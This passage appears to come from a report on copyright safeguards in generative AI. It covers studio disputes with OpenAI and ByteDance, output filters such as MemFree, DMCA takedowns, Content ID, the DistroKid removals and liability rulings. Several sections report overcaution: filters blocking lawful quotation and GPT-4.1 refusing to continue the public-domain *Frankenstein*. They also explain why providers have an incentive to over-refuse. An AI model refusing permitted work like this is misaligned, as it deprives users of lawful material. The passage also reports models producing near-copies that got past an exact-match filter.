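The consent rule had a gap too, because it didn't cover historical figures. In October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. That December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, so its restrictions weren't tested for long.

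ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a similar dispute over Seedance 2.0, which it released in February 2026. A realistic video of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting on a roof attracted a lot of attention (Hutchinson, *TikTok owner ByteDance signs Motion Picture Association deal*, 2026). Disney, Netflix, Sony Pictures and two other studios sent cease-and-desist letters within days. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, then sent its own, its first to a major AI company (Axios, *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026).

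ByteDance told the BBC that it was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorized use of "intellectual property and likeness by users", Screen Daily reported. Two US senators called such pledges "a delay tactic" and wanted the company to shut down Seedance 2.0 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*). Instead, ByteDance began a cautious worldwide release at the end of March, with watermarks and new restrictions (The Next Web, *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0*, 2026).

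On August 17, 2026, ByteDance and the association signed an agreement to strengthen copyright safeguards on Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. According to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), ByteDance said newer versions had stronger protections, and both sides promised to keep working on them. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance strikes global deal with Hollywood to protect IP in generative AI* describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding that also covers TikTok and the video editor CapCut.

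The newer restrictions seem to work better. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* summarizes a Deadline report on research that found Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to imitate Hollywood films. A full test would also need to include requests for original superheroes with capes and masks, as well as for studio characters, and count how many of each the system refused.

The studios have a strong incentive to look for characters that the filter misses, but neither they nor ByteDance represents an independent animator whose original hero the filter rejects. The agreement may also do little to protect that animator's own characters from imitation, since the association represents the major studios.

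### Filtering outputs

An output filter can work without information about the user's intent. MemFree, one of the methods in CoTaEval, checks each token before adding it to the text. If the token would complete a sequence of words from a blocked work, the program substitutes the model's next-ranked token and checks again.

The filter often stops exact copying, but Wei and colleagues found that the model tended to produce near-copies instead, with a misspelling or an extra space that got them past the filter. Exact-match tests also miss near-copies, which is why they missed so much of *The Great Gatsby* in Cooper and colleagues' experiments.

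Wei and colleagues also tested models that hadn't been trained on the blocked articles but received them along with the question, as in retrieval-augmented generation:

| Method | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Factual score, 7B | Win rate, Llama 2 70B | Factual score, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.4% | 53.9 | 15.9% | 59.5 |
| Instruction not to reproduce protected text | 59.1% | 54.3 | 28.4% | 59.4 |
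| MemFree | 45.7% | 47.3 | 62.8% | 51.4 |

The instruction did best on the smaller model but much worse than MemFree on the larger one, so the best safeguard for one model may not be the best for its successor. MemFree also lowered the factual scores by about 12% to 14%, because an accurate answer sometimes has to use the same words as the article, such as names and dates.

Another method in the study, R-CAD, looks up the blocked article that best matches the request and steers the model away from the words that article makes likely. It roughly halved generation speed. When Wei and colleagues made sure it found the right article, the factual score for blocked articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7, because steering the model away from an article's wording also steered it away from the facts.

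GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has had an output filter for years. When the filter is on, Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. GitHub's research had found matches of that length with the training data in about 1% of suggestions.

Wei and colleagues criticize this kind of filter for missing copies whose matching parts are separated by other text. It also blocks code it should allow, because public code includes routine passages that many programmers would write independently and code whose licence allows reuse. This does little harm, since a programmer can write a few lines by hand, but it would do more if the filter stopped a scholar from quoting a novel.

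Refusing to reproduce a whole book can also be wrong. In the book extraction experiments, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after a first chapter. That is arguably the right response for a recent novel, but *Frankenstein* was published in 1818 and anyone may copy it. If every refusal counted as a success, a system would look better the more public-domain books it withheld.

Filtering also limits what a developer can achieve by deleting data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognize Spider-Man to block him, so its developer probably has to train it on pictures of him. The system may therefore still contain information about Spider-Man even if the model contains none. This matters for a rule against using the pictures at all, but not for a ban on outputs.

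### Takedown after publication

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can generally avoid paying damages for what its users upload if it removes material promptly after a copyright owner complains. The user can object, and the website may then restore the material unless the owner sues. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examines how well this works. It uses a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of which automated systems sent to Google's search engine.

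In 4.2% of the requests, the material clearly didn't match the work the owner claimed to be protecting. At that rate, about 4.5 million requests targeted the wrong material. Another 28.4% had other problems, such as not identifying the work properly or ignoring a plausible claim of fair use, though some of these probably concerned real infringement. The study couldn't count the infringing pages that nobody reported.

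#### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's Content ID system compares every upload with recordings and videos that copyright owners have supplied, without waiting for a complaint. When it finds a match, the owner can block the upload, collect its advertising revenue or just track how many people watch it. Owners choose to collect the revenue for more than 90% of claims, so a false match usually costs the uploader money but leaves the video online.

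In the first half of 2021, the first period for which YouTube published figures, Content ID accounted for about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of the disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims failed. For 2024, YouTube reported about 2.2 billion claims, and uploaders again disputed fewer than 1%. If the same share failed as in 2021, nearly 7 million claims failed that year.

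Some of the 99% of claims that go undisputed may still be wrong. An uploader may not think a few dollars of advertising revenue is worth a dispute, or may be afraid of losing their channel if the owner escalates the dispute to a formal takedown. The 60% is also an imperfect measure, because it can include cases where the owner didn't respond. None of these figures measures how many copies Content ID failed to match.

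The system is also more accurate at finding a recording than at deciding whether its use is lawful. It can correctly identify ten seconds of a song in a review that lawfully includes them. Two musicians who license the same drum loop may trigger claims against each other, though neither copied the other.

#### The DistroKid removals

DistroKid delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services for an annual fee. In September 2026 Universal Music Group sued it, alleging deceptive trade practices and accusing it of flooding those services with undisclosed AI music (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*). The next month, independent musicians began reporting that DistroKid had removed their work. *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) described the company as "aggressively purging tracks", including those of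 artists who denied doing anything wrong.

ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that DistroKid confirmed removing "a small number" of recordings after claims from Universal. Josh Sahunta of Nashville, one of the musicians affected, had his royalties frozen and was not told what he had allegedly infringed. That makes the claim almost impossible to answer, because he can't compare the two songs or show that he wrote his first without knowing which song his is supposed to resemble.

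It isn't clear how many of the removals were mistakes. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asked how many of the removed recordings weren't made with AI, but the answer wouldn't give the number of mistakes, because a song made without AI can still infringe and one made with AI may not resemble anything in Universal's catalogue.

Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, blames software that can't tell human music from AI music. DistroKid's explanation refers instead to Universal's claims, and the two explanations would need different remedies. If an AI detector made the mistakes, a musician could respond with session recordings or drafts. Those wouldn't be enough against a claim of resemblance, because a person can copy a song by hand.

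### Who answers for an output

How strict these measures are depends partly on who is liable when an imitation gets through. In the Getty case, Stability AI argued that its users were responsible for the watermarks because they wrote the prompts. Mrs Justice Smith disagreed, because users had no real control over whether a watermark appeared, while Stability had chosen the training data and could have filtered out watermarked pictures. Her finding concerned trademarks, since Getty had dropped its copyright claim over outputs.

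The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the user produces the output and should be held responsible for it. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had selected the lyrics as training data, designed and trained the models, and operated them. The users' prompts were simple requests that didn't determine the wording of the answers.

That reasoning is persuasive when someone asks for a song's lyrics and gets them, but less so the more work the user does. Someone who pastes in half a lyric and repeatedly pushes the model to complete it has much more influence over the result. Both rulings depend on who controlled the infringing feature, so a court could reasonably hold such a user responsible, alone or together with the developer.

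A simple calculation shows why this affects filtering. Suppose that an infringing output costs whoever is responsible $1,000. Releasing an output is worthwhile for that person only if:

chance of infringement < gain from releasing the output ÷ cost if it infringes

A developer that earns one cent from an answer should block it if the chance of infringement is above 1 in 100,000. A user who values the answer at $5 would accept a risk of up to 1 in 200, even if they had to pay for any infringement. The developer should therefore block an answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of infringing, even though the user would accept that risk. Developers are less strict than this calculation suggests because they lose customers if they refuse too much, but they don't bear the full cost of a refusal.

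| Who pays for an infringing output | What the provider has reason to do |
|---|---|
| The provider, every time | Block anything that carries even a small risk |
| The user who wrote the prompt | Block little, unless bad publicity or lawsuits threaten |
| The provider, but only if it ignores a complaint | Wait for complaints, then remove material without much checking |
| The provider, if the customer left the filters on | Make the filters strict and discourage customers from turning them off |

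The third row may help explain DistroKid's behavior. Since its customers pay an annual fee, one song earns the company very little, and defending it against Universal could cost a great deal. Removing the song is cheaper even if the claim is probably wrong.

The fourth row describes the indemnities that AI companies offer, which are promises to defend customers against lawsuits and pay any damages. In September 2023 Microsoft offered one to commercial customers of its Copilot assistants, provided that they used the built-in filters and weren't trying to infringe. Google and OpenAI announced similar ones within about two months. OpenAI's covered customers of its business product, ChatGPT Enterprise, and developers who build on its models, but not people with free accounts.

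Under OpenAI's terms, a customer loses the protection by ignoring or disabling a relevant filter, modifying the output, or using it with reason to know that it probably infringed. These conditions are sensible, since OpenAI can't control what a customer does with a text after receiving it. But they also make false refusals harder to avoid, because a publisher that turns off a filter that keeps blocking lawful quotations takes on the legal risk for everything else the filter would have caught.

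The indemnities also cover copying much better than resemblance. Both OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms exclude trademark claims that arise from a customer's use of an output in business. If a tea company's AI-generated logo happens to look like a competitor's, the company has to defend itself, even though it couldn't have known what the system learned from. The provider has little financial reason to check new logos against existing ones, so the customer has to search the trademark register before using one.
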